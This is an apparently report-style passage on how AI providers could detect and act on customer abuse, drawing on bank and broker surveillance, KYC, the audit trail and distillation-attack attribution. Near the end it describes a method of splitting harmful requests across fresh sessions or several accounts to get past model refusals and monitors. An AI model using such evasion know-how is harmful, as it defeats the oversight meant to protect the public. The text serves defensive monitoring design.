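In the last row, the two monitors flag exactly the same innocent sessions, and the provider would do slightly better without the second one. It matters less here if both monitors miss the same abuse, because the second never receives the sessions that the first one missed. A provider should therefore test the second monitor on the first one's false alerts. The provider will probably gain more from a second monitor that uses different information, such as account age and payment method, than from one that reads the same text.

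### When to act on a suspicion

The earlier thresholds for logging, review, blocking and suspension follow from comparing two average costs. If *p* is the probability that a customer is abusive, acting costs (1 − *p*)*C*, where *C* is again the cost of acting against an innocent customer. Doing nothing costs *pL*, where *L* (called *H* above) is the loss from missing an abusive one. The provider should act when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

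*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

*L* includes only the loss that the action would prevent, so it is smaller for a ban if the customer can open an account elsewhere, as Cerisano did.

| Action | *C* | *L* | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Ban | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Police report, small fraud | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| Police report, planned mass poisoning | 380 | 37,620 | 1% |

The units are again invented. A warning does little harm to an innocent customer, but *L* is also low because a guilty customer learns to be more careful. A police report can harm an innocent customer far more than a ban, because officers may question the customer or seize computers, and the provider can't undo that by restoring the account. Reporting a small fraud achieves little when the police are unlikely to pursue it, so the threshold is very high. Reporting a suspected plan to kill many people can be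 sensible even if the suspicion is probably wrong.

In the example, an alert from the first monitor alone (0.9% precision) doesn't justify even a warning, while one that has passed both monitors (30%) justifies a warning but not a ban. Suppose reviewers then confirm 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 77 abusive sessions and 10 innocent ones, a precision of 88%, which is high enough for the provider to start banning. It would still ban up to 3,650 innocent customers a year. The 88% is an average and may include cases with much weaker evidence, so the provider should apply the 60% threshold for bans to each case separately.

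### What alerts lead to in finance

UK and EU firms that suspect market abuse must send their regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 concerned manipulation. About nine in ten were about shares. The 2024 total was 4,527, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that numbers also fell slightly across the EU.

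A drop in reports doesn't necessarily mean less enforcement. In Hickman & Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026), a partner at the law firm says the FCA was stepping up enforcement while these reports declined. More than 70% of UK market abuse investigations start from a STOR, according to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*. STOR totals can't be used to measure the precision of firms' alerts, because they exclude alerts that firms reviewed and dismissed.

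Transaction monitoring produces far more reports. US banks and brokers send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. That is about 13,000 a day, whereas the FCA gets about 15 STORs per working day, few enough that somebody could read each one. The two figures cover different countries and crimes, but the evidence also differs, because a bank rarely sees the crime behind a payment.

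The best-known figures on what happens to banks' alerts are old. They come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, for which the trade group surveyed 19 of its member banks in 2018. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry from the police or another agency. If that rate held for all 19 banks, there was one inquiry for roughly every 625 alerts. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related work.

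The 4% figure probably understates how many SARs are useful, because the trade group wanted lighter rules and a SAR can be useful without anyone calling the bank about it. Still, high false alarm rates are not unusual. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites an estimate that over 98% of banks' alarms can be false.

Filing is also slow. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites another survey by the trade group, in which banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. At $60 an hour, each SAR would cost $1,285 by the survey's figure or $119 by FinCEN's. By either figure, a provider that had to write such reports would spend much longer on each confirmed case than the ten minutes in the example.

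FinCEN's figures show that investigators use the reports mostly after they have a suspect. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one report on the main subject, including the reports that banks file automatically for cash transactions over $10,000. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a report, and nine in ten of those began with a SAR. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports, though the reports did not necessarily lead to the arrests. In a survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 90% said it had helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low.

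Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes from these figures that the system doesn't work. Anthony estimates from earlier years' totals that 275 tax investigations began with a SAR, or one for every 17,500 SARs. This leaves out investigations that other agencies started, so the true yield must be higher. Still, if investigators mainly use SARs to look people up, Anthony has a fair point that they could ask the bank for records once they have a suspect. An AI provider that keeps its logs could likewise answer questions about a suspect without first reporting thousands of customers.

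In April 2026 FinCEN proposed what its *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls a fundamental reform, intended to let banks concentrate on the information most useful to law enforcement about the most serious threats. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a shift from following procedures to measurable effectiveness, but within the existing structure. The law firm Pillsbury adds that FinCEN would generally take major supervisory action only over significant or systemic failures. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported that the overhaul was still only a proposal in late October.

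New wording may not be enough to make banks file fewer reports. Pacheco's *How FinCEN is pushing banks to use AI in AML*, an article from a compliance software company, summarizes a comment from the bank HSBC warning that banks will hesitate to cut low-value alerts as long as examiners reward volume. Banks also have little besides volume to judge their reporting by. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* notes that the usual measures of a SAR's quality, such as clear writing and correctly ticked boxes, don't show whether it helped the police.

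### Crying wolf

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a game between a bank and a government to explain why a bank would file reports it doesn't believe in. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

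Let *q* be the probability that a transaction with a reassuring signal is money laundering after all, *I* the probability that the government uncovers laundering the bank didn't report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. Staying silent about such a transaction costs the bank *qIF* on average. It will therefore report even the transactions it considers harmless once

*F* > *c*/(*qI*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions the signal flags, a report raises the government's estimate of the probability of laundering from 1% to 8.3%, and the absence of a report lowers it to 0.11%. If the bank reports every transaction, the estimate stays at 1%.

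The fine must also be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. With a monitoring cost of $5 per transaction and a 10% chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, the limits are:

| Cost of filing a report | Lowest fine that makes the bank monitor | Highest fine before it reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $17,600 | $892,000 |
| $10 | $6,800 | $89,200 |
| $0.50 | $5,600 | $4,460 |

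If each report costs the bank 50 cents, no fine works, because any fine big enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. Takáts therefore suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others less informative, and the fee gives the bank a reason to take that into account. In the model, fines should also be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates these harder anyway, so a bank that fails to report them is already more likely to be caught.

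Takáts finds that US data from 1996 to 2004 are consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose steeply, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Much else happened in those years, including the attacks of September 11, 2001, so this is weak evidence that the extra reports caused the decline.

Later studies of Italy disagree. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) analyzed reports from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks probably reported too many innocent customers but probably also missed fewer launderers. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Pressure on a bank that was hardly monitoring can improve its reports, which the model also allows for.

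The model's weakest assumption is that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. A real SAR describes what happened, and an agency with good software may be able to rank millions of them. If so, extra reports do less damage than in the model, though the software would also produce false alarms.

Language models make excessive reporting a pressing issue. In late 2025, officials from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, met several banks to urge more care with AI-written suspicious activity reports, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports*. They reportedly reprimanded one major bank privately. AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports and warned that banks might be filing in bulk to avoid penalties.

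This is close to what the model predicts, since banks fear fines and can now file cheaply. It doesn't show that reports have become less informative, because The Decoder gives no figures on their number or usefulness. Miller also said that banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, so the feared flood may not have happened.

A few months later AUSTRAC wrote to wealth managers with the opposite complaint, that 98% of them had filed no reports in 2025 and three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the total. In the model, firms behave this way when the expected fine is too low to make monitoring worthwhile. The same level of fines can therefore be too high for some firms and too low for others.

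A law that fined AI providers only for the dangerous customers they failed to report would give them the same incentives that banks have. Those incentives might even be stronger, because a provider already has the whole conversation and a model that can summarize it, so an extra report would take almost no effort.

### Who pays for mistakes

| | False alarm | Missed abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Review time, lost fees, appeals | Lawsuits, damaged reputation |
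| Customer | Loss of service, possible police inquiry | Usually nothing |
| Police | Time spent on an innocent person | A harder investigation later |
| Victim | Delay, if police are busy with false reports | The harm itself |

The provider decides whom to ban, but its customers and the victims of abuse bear most of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a small software company pays $1,000 a year for API access and would lose another $49,000 in business if it were wrongly banned. Missed abuse would cost the provider $9,000 and victims $91,000. The provider would minimize its own expected losses by banning when the probability of abuse exceeds 10% (1,000 out of 10,000), but the threshold that minimizes everyone's losses is 33% (50,000 out of 150,000), so the provider bans too readily. If missed abuse would cost the provider only $500, its own threshold rises to 67%, and it will tolerate customers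 it ought to ban. Making the provider liable for harm to victims would correct this leniency, but it would make the provider even quicker to ban in the first case, unless wrongly banned customers could also claim compensation.

Bank customers are poorly placed to seek redress for false alarms. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that AI makes suspicion harder to contest, because it comes from patterns across many pieces of data instead of one act that the customer could explain. Banks are also not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. Even prominent people can be wrongly reported, and Takáts mentions a false money laundering report about Bob Dole, the former US Senate majority leader.

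US regulators have recently encouraged banks to be more open with customers. According to Morrison Foerster, a joint statement of September 2026 confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it closed an account over suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal a suspicious activity report. An AI provider that has made no confidential report has even less reason to withhold an explanation from a banned customer.

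### Appeals and researchers

Appeals catch some wrongful bans. The provider in the earlier example bans 77 abusive and 10 innocent customers a day. If 80% of the innocent customers appeal, but only 20% of the abusive ones do, it receives about 23 appeals a day, of which 8, or roughly a third, are justified. If each appeal takes an hour to review, they cost about $1,400 a day, half as much as the original reviews. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal, because the original reviewer may misunderstand the case in the same way again.

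Successful appeals also give the provider labeled false alarms, which it can use to adjust its monitors. This sample is biased, because some innocent customers move to a competitor instead of appealing. A low number of successful appeals may therefore mean that the bans are accurate, or that the process is slow and customers don't expect it to help.

The average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million daily sessions are legitimate security research, and the monitor flags 30% of them. That makes 6,000 false alerts, more than half of the total. The false-positive rate for everyone else is only 0.04%. A researcher with three sessions a day would almost certainly trigger an alert within a week.

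An alert is weak evidence of abuse when the customer is a security researcher. The monitor flags 90% of abusive sessions and 30% of innocent research sessions, so an alert only triples the odds of abuse. For other customers, an alert multiplies the odds by more than 2,000. A provider that bans accounts after a certain number of alerts would therefore ban its security researchers first, with little evidence that they had done anything wrong.

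At the 0.1% threshold for blocking weapons requests in the earlier example, as many as 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests could be innocent. Some would come from biologists developing vaccines or tests for diseases that could be used as weapons. If a block delays their work, the public is less protected against the threat the block was meant to reduce. Similarly, blocking a security researcher who is trying to reproduce a software flaw can keep the flaw from being fixed. *C* should include these losses, although they don't appear in the provider's accounts.

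A higher threshold for everyone would help researchers but also let more abuse through. It is better to give recognized researchers a separate threshold and a reviewer who understands their field. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, so the provider has to check who is asking.

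## Identifying the customer behind an account

A US broker must verify a customer's identity when opening an account. It collects a name, an address, a date of birth and a government ID number, usually a Social Security number, and checks them against documents or databases. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from anti-money-laundering law rather than the rules on trade surveillance, though surveillance teams use the results. For a company, the broker must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US rules count anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it.

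FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* mentions brokers that verified customers' identities late or automatically approved accounts despite invalid Social Security numbers. Even a careful check can miss a nominee account, where the documents are genuine but the person they describe is acting for someone else. FINRA suspects that manipulators use nominee accounts to buy shares in small companies' initial public offerings. Coordinated sales may later move those shares into the foreign omnibus accounts mentioned earlier.

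A broker also can't learn from KYC what its customer does elsewhere. Each of Cerisano's eight brokers could have verified his identity correctly and still seen only its own part of the alleged scheme.

### One customer code at two brokers

The Consolidated Audit Trail fills this gap with a customer code that is the same at every broker. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains how the system creates the code. Suppose a trader has accounts at brokers A and B, which label the accounts A-118 and B-903 (all codes here are invented). According to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, these labels must not be the real account numbers.

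1. Each broker runs the trader's Social Security number through the same formula, and both get the same result, T7.
2. Each broker sends T7, but not the number itself, to an isolated part of the audit trail.
3. That system converts T7 into a second code, C42, which the brokers never see.
4. The audit trail attaches C42 to the orders from both A-118 and B-903.
5. A regulator who notices suspicious orders from A-118 looks up C42, finds B-903, and puts the orders from both accounts in time order.
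6. To learn the trader's name, the regulator asks either broker who holds the account.

For Cerisano's alleged trading in January 2025, such a search would list the decoy sell orders at one broker together with the purchases of 15,700 shares at the other. Brokers use the older system, electronic blue sheets, to send regulators customers' names and trades on request. It covers only executed trades, so it would show the purchases but not the canceled decoys. It also lacks the audit trail's codes and labels, which makes the two sets of records hard to match. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC asks whether a new request system should replace electronic blue sheets.

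The audit trail is too slow to stop a spoof. Brokers report each day's orders by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators receive the corrected and linked records six days after the trade. If they then request the customer's name through the blue sheets, the broker has ten business days to answer.

The customer code has gaps as well. It covers only the account holder and anyone the broker has authorized to trade in the account, so it can link a man to his wife's account if he is on file as its trader, but not to a nominee account that he controls secretly. Foreign customers may end up with several codes because they can show different brokers different government documents.

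A separate rule requires anyone who trades two million shares, or $20 million worth, in a day to register with the SEC as a large trader and give each broker an identification number. Cerisano's eleven-minute round trip came to about $1.9 million, so it would not have triggered the rule by itself.

### Privacy, cost and control of the audit trail

Under the original plan, the audit trail was to collect customers' Social Security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC dropped the requirement for Social Security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, then for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the 2025 change to foreigners and companies and approved deleting the personal data already in the system.

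Critics now want to remove the customer code too. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports an objection from the American Securities Association, a trade group for brokers and financial advisers, that the code gives every investor a permanent, searchable trading history in a system that must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users. The group was responding to a report about an SEC employee who opened enforcement files at home without authorization and let them be seen by her adult son, who posted a screenshot on X.

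That lapse illustrates a danger that replacing names with codes only partly removes, because an employee with access could still look up the trading behind a code and might recognize whose it is. The lapse happened in a different SEC system, though, so it doesn't show that the audit trail is insecure.

In late 2025, the exchanges and FINRA asked for comments on abolishing the code. The New York Stock Exchange opposes this unless another customer identifier replaces it, because exchanges use the code to supervise trading and without it would ask brokers for customer data more often. Keeping fewer central records could therefore lead brokers to send more investors' names to regulators.

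The other complaint is cost. In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the budget reached $248 million for 2025 before a series of cuts brought it down to about $156 million for 2026. Costs exceeded the estimate partly because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year. The customer information system, which is used to identify customers, accounted for only about $35.5 million of the 2025 budget, or one-seventh.

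The industry has also fought over who pays for the CAT. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the previous funding model, mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. The interim model splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory organization, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association went back to court over funding in March 2026.

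On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) says that the SEC wants Congress to fund the system and expects to cut costs by more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data they do now, but directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had supported funding by Congress, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). The SEC is taking comments until January 25, 2027, so the exchanges and FINRA still run the audit trail.

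### Omnibus accounts and resellers

Even a complete audit trail identifies only the account holder. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains that when a foreign bank pools its clients' trades in an omnibus account, the US broker knows the bank but not the clients. The customer code therefore identifies only the bank. Some people who committed frauds in low-priced shares hid behind several layers of such intermediaries. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2020) warns brokers that the risk is higher when they don't know who ultimately owns the shares.

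US regulators allow these accounts, but anti-money-laundering law still makes the broker responsible for reporting suspicious activity in them. The law firm Davis Polk (2021) notes that a broker must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) about a suspicious transaction whether or not the person who requested it legally counts as its customer. This duty gives the broker a reason to ask the foreign bank who placed a trade, and to restrict the account if the bank won't answer.

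An AI provider could treat resellers the same way. It could require a reseller to keep its own customer records, answer questions about particular sessions and cut off abusive users, without checking every end user's identity itself. The provider has an advantage over the broker because it receives the text of each request, which can reveal more about the sender than an order to buy 500 shares. A reseller's traffic might include a student's essays and a company's source code, which clearly come from different people.

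### What an AI provider can check

At sign-up, a provider can verify an email address and a phone number, or ask for a government ID. When OpenAI introduced verification for organizations in April 2025, it asked for an ID and let each ID verify only one organization every 90 days. An ID check shows that a real person is connected with the organization, but unlike a beneficial ownership check, it doesn't establish who owns the organization. It also doesn't establish who will use the organization's API keys.

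Payment data lets the provider rely partly on a bank's KYC checks, because the bank has normally verified the cardholder. A card that pays for 50 supposedly unrelated accounts is also good evidence that one person or company controls them. Prepaid cards and payments through intermediaries weaken both inferences.

Device data, such as the browser and operating system used at sign-up, is less useful for an API than for a website. A customer may register once on a laptop and then send millions of requests from a rented server that many other customers may also use.

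OpenAI asks developers who build on its API to include a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. It suggests hashing the username or email address, which means scrambling it with a fixed formula so that OpenAI never receives the original. If one user of a tutoring app asks for help with a weapon, OpenAI can act against that user instead of cutting off the whole app.

This identifier is closer to a broker's account label than to the audit trail's customer code. Each developer chooses how to generate it, so the same person may have unrelated identifiers in two applications. If all developers hashed email addresses with the same formula, the identifiers would match, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them too and identify the users on it. The audit trail's second conversion protects against the same problem with Social Security numbers, which have only about a billion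 possible values. That conversion requires a central body that brokers and regulators both trust, and AI providers have no such body.

| How requests arrive | What the provider knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Account holder, payment method, sign-up device | Anyone secretly controlling the account |
| Application built on the API | The developer, and perhaps a code for each user | Users' names and their activity in other applications |
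| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's customers |
| Cloud platform | Whatever the cloud company passes on | Payment and identity records, which the cloud company holds |
| Zero-retention contract | The customer | Past prompts and responses |

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store what the customer sends or receives. The provider still knows whom to bill, and a monitor can score each request as it arrives, but an investigator can't go back and read last month's conversations. A broker can't offer its customers such a contract, because the law requires it to keep records of their orders.

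### 24,000 accounts and three companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) shows that a group can use an AI model on a large scale without revealing who it is. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large networks of accounts.

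| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing fitted the company's public product plans |

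Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the time it was sent and the IP address it came from. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata fields led it to particular people, and publishing them would help others avoid detection. It also compared IP addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Shared payment methods and synchronized traffic are good evidence that accounts belong together, but they may lead only to the proxy service that opened them. To name the company behind the requests, Anthropic needed evidence linking the accounts to that company, such as a match with an employee's public profile. Without the underlying data, outsiders can't tell how strong these matches were. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but it competes with these companies and uses the report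 to argue for export controls on AI chips.

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. A busy developer could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's volume would have missed much of this activity. But volumes varied widely, and Moonshot's use of hundreds of accounts works out to at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000. Like an omnibus account, the network combined many customers' activity, but it disguised itself as thousands of separate customers, whereas a broker knows which accounts are omnibus accounts. Some of the requests went through cloud platforms rather than Anthropic's own API, and when Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

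Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A coordinated switch like this, or similarities in their prompts, can link accounts that have no card or address in common, even when each account looks like an ordinary customer.

Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and begun sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. A security research program may give its members abilities that the provider withholds from other users.

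### The 2023 proposal for compute providers

An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023), recommended that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of customers who used more than a set amount of computation. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government could order the companies to deny access. Egan and Heim modeled the scheme on banks' KYC rules.

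They argued that the scheme wouldn't reduce customers' privacy, because cloud companies already measure how much computation each customer uses in order to bill for it. That is a fair point about training a large model, which takes an enormous number of chips for weeks or months. But the scheme covered only AI development. Someone who misuses an existing model through an API doesn't rent chips, and the cloud company's usage figures wouldn't distinguish phishing emails from recipes.

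An executive order later that month took up part of the idea, telling the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for foreign customers who trained large models on US cloud services. The department's January 2024 proposal also covered identity checks, including by foreign resellers. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, says in an undated explainer that no such scheme exists for cloud or AI companies. AI companies that check customers' identities, such as OpenAI, do so under their own policies.

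### Who should have to show identification?

Identity checks do most to deter abuse that needs many accounts. If each account required a different verified person, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 real or stolen identities, and replacing banned accounts would become expensive. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only one account, possibly in their own name. The check doesn't make that person's request harder to send, though it may discourage them and it gives the police someone to look for.

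Checking everybody would also turn away many honest customers. Suppose a provider gets a million applications a year, of which 20,000 are fraudulent, and a check stops 80% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly rejects 2% of the rest (the figures are invented). It would stop 16,000 fraudulent accounts and reject 19,600 honest customers, some because they lack an accepted document or live in a country the check doesn't cover. Others would never apply, including journalists and dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

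If only the 50,000 customers who want sensitive capabilities had to pass the check, it would wrongly reject at most 1,000. Limiting the check in this way suits hacking and biology, where the provider can name the capabilities it wants to restrict. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a genuine security firm that looks for weaknesses in a bank's systems and has evidence that it uses the model responsibly. The limited check does little against copying, because the companies in Anthropic's report were after ordinary skills such as coding and data analysis. To address copying, the provider could let customers start without identification and ask for it when their accounts appear to be linked. An honest customer who shares an internet address with a proxy service could then resolve the matter by showing a document.

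Tying prompts to a verified name is also more intrusive than tying trades to one. BlueDot Impact notes that people use AI as a therapist or a close friend, though they hardly need a model's most dangerous capabilities for that. A customer code shared by all AI companies would be much more intrusive still, because it could link a medical question put to one company with a legal question put to another. It would catch abusers who spread their requests across several providers, but the American Securities Association's objection to a permanent, searchable history would apply much more strongly. A government that required such a record might also face constitutional limits.

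A provider can separate names from activity, as the audit trail does, without creating a common code. It can keep identity documents in one system and prompts in another, label the prompts with its own code, and let an investigator look up the name only after opening a case. The separation would be less complete than in the audit trail, because people often put names, addresses and employers in their prompts.

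## Finding accounts that act together

Two accounts with different names, cards and brokers can still belong to one scheme. Cross-account linkage, which means establishing that accounts share a controller or act together, must then rely on their behavior. Surveillance teams look for synchronized orders, circular trades, and groups of accounts that trade mostly with each other.

### Orders that arrive in step

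Traders who follow one person's instructions tend to buy and sell in the same minutes. Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011), in *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors from Real Data*, looked for such groups in 1.9 million orders that 66,861 investors placed on the Shanghai Futures Exchange over nine trading days in September 2008. For each investor, they added up the contracts ordered in each minute, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. Their worked example has two investors who placed orders in five different minutes between them:

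| Minute | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Investor 2 | 3 | −2 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation coefficient measures how closely the two rows rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of the two investors' deviations from their own averages, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here that is 8 / (2.76 × 3.03) = 0.96, so the two investors trade in nearly the same pattern.

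The study included only investors who had placed orders in at least 15 different minutes of a day, because five minutes of activity would be weak evidence. This excluded about 90% of investors. It linked two investors when their correlation exceeded 0.90 and kept the groups that appeared on at least two of the nine days, which left 18 groups. The exchange's records and staff confirmed that 17 of them were connected, typically through a shared family, company or neighborhood. In some groups, a hidden controller operated all the accounts.

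That is high precision, but the study can't show how many groups it missed. Wang and colleagues also caution that a connected group isn't necessarily criminal, since relatives may copy each other's trades. The method also ignores negative correlations, so it doesn't link two accounts that trade with each other, because one buys whenever the other sells.

### A wash-trading ring

When accounts trade with each other, investigators can follow the trades. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events. Polymarket didn't verify users' identities or charge trading fees, but every trade between its accounts, called wallets, was public.

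One ring of three wallets, A, B and C, traded on January 4, 2025, in a market on whether the Baltimore Ravens would win a football championship. A "Yes" share paid $1 if the Ravens won, and a "No" share paid $1 if they didn't.

| Time | Trade | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:24:51 | A buys 63,000 Yes at $0.212; B buys 63,000 No at $0.788 | 63,000 Yes | 63,000 No | 0 |
| 14:26:13 | B sells its No shares to C at $0.788 | 63,000 Yes | 0 | 63,000 No |
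| 14:26:47 | A and C sell their shares at the original prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In under two minutes, the ring added 189,000 shares to the market's recorded volume, and no one made or lost money. A and C never traded again, while B repeated the routine with other wallets in other markets. The likely motive was that users expected Polymarket to give out free digital tokens based on past activity.

An earlier method looks for accounts that trade in a closed circle. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, drew a graph with a dot for each account and a line for each trade, and searched it for groups in which every account can be reached from every other. They then checked whether some set of trades within the group over a short period had left every member's position unchanged. This method fails when an outsider trades with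 a member of the group. In another Polymarket example, two wallets passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order happened to match one of theirs and left them both holding shares.

Sirolly and colleagues instead give each wallet a score that depends on its trading partners. The starting score is the share of the wallet's volume in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it sold what it had bought or nearly all of it. They then recalculate every score repeatedly until the scores settle:

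new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners).

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. In a ring whose members all close their positions and trade only with each other, every score stays at 1. A market maker also closes its positions constantly, so it starts at 1 too. If its customers all hold their bets to the end and trade with nobody else, they start at 0, and the scores settle at 2/3 for the market maker and 1/3 for the customers. The algorithm flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market between 0.8 and 0.99, so it doesn't flag these trades.

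The algorithm flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume since November 2022 and 14% of its wallets. In December 2024 the flagged share of weekly volume approached 60%. These are estimates, because nobody knows which trades were fake, but some of the groups are hard to explain except as fake trading. Two hundred wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded 116 million shares, almost entirely among themselves, and lost a combined $57.86. The algorithm didn't flag the trades of another wallet that repeatedly sold shares to 1,811 apparent accomplices and bought them back.

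Innocent trades within one firm can look like wash trades. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) requires brokers to have policies on self-trades, in which two orders from the same firm match by accident and the shares don't change owner. FINRA generally treats these trades as genuine when the orders come from unrelated algorithms or separate strategies.

Circular trades have no counterpart in API traffic, because customers send requests to the provider, not to each other. An AI provider can still draw a graph of its accounts, but the lines have to represent similar requests or timing, as in the Shanghai study.

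### Building up evidence across accounts

Splitting a harmful task makes it harder for a model to recognize, even when one user sends all the parts. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects and counted an attempt as successful if it obtained at least half of the components. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole project was in a single prompt and 37.4% of the time when each part went to a fresh session.

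Their detector keeps a checklist of harmful components for each user. It ticks items as they appear in the user's sessions and never unticks them, so harmless sessions in between make no difference, however many there are. It raises an alert once a user has enough of the items for one type of attack. The detector assumes the attacker uses only one user ID, so to catch an attacker with several accounts, a provider would first have to link the accounts and then combine their checklists.

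Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, drop that assumption. Their monitor compares each request with earlier requests from all accounts:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1. A provider could use a probe like the one from Alfano and colleagues for this step.
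2. A second program embeds the conversation (turns its meaning into a list of numbers).
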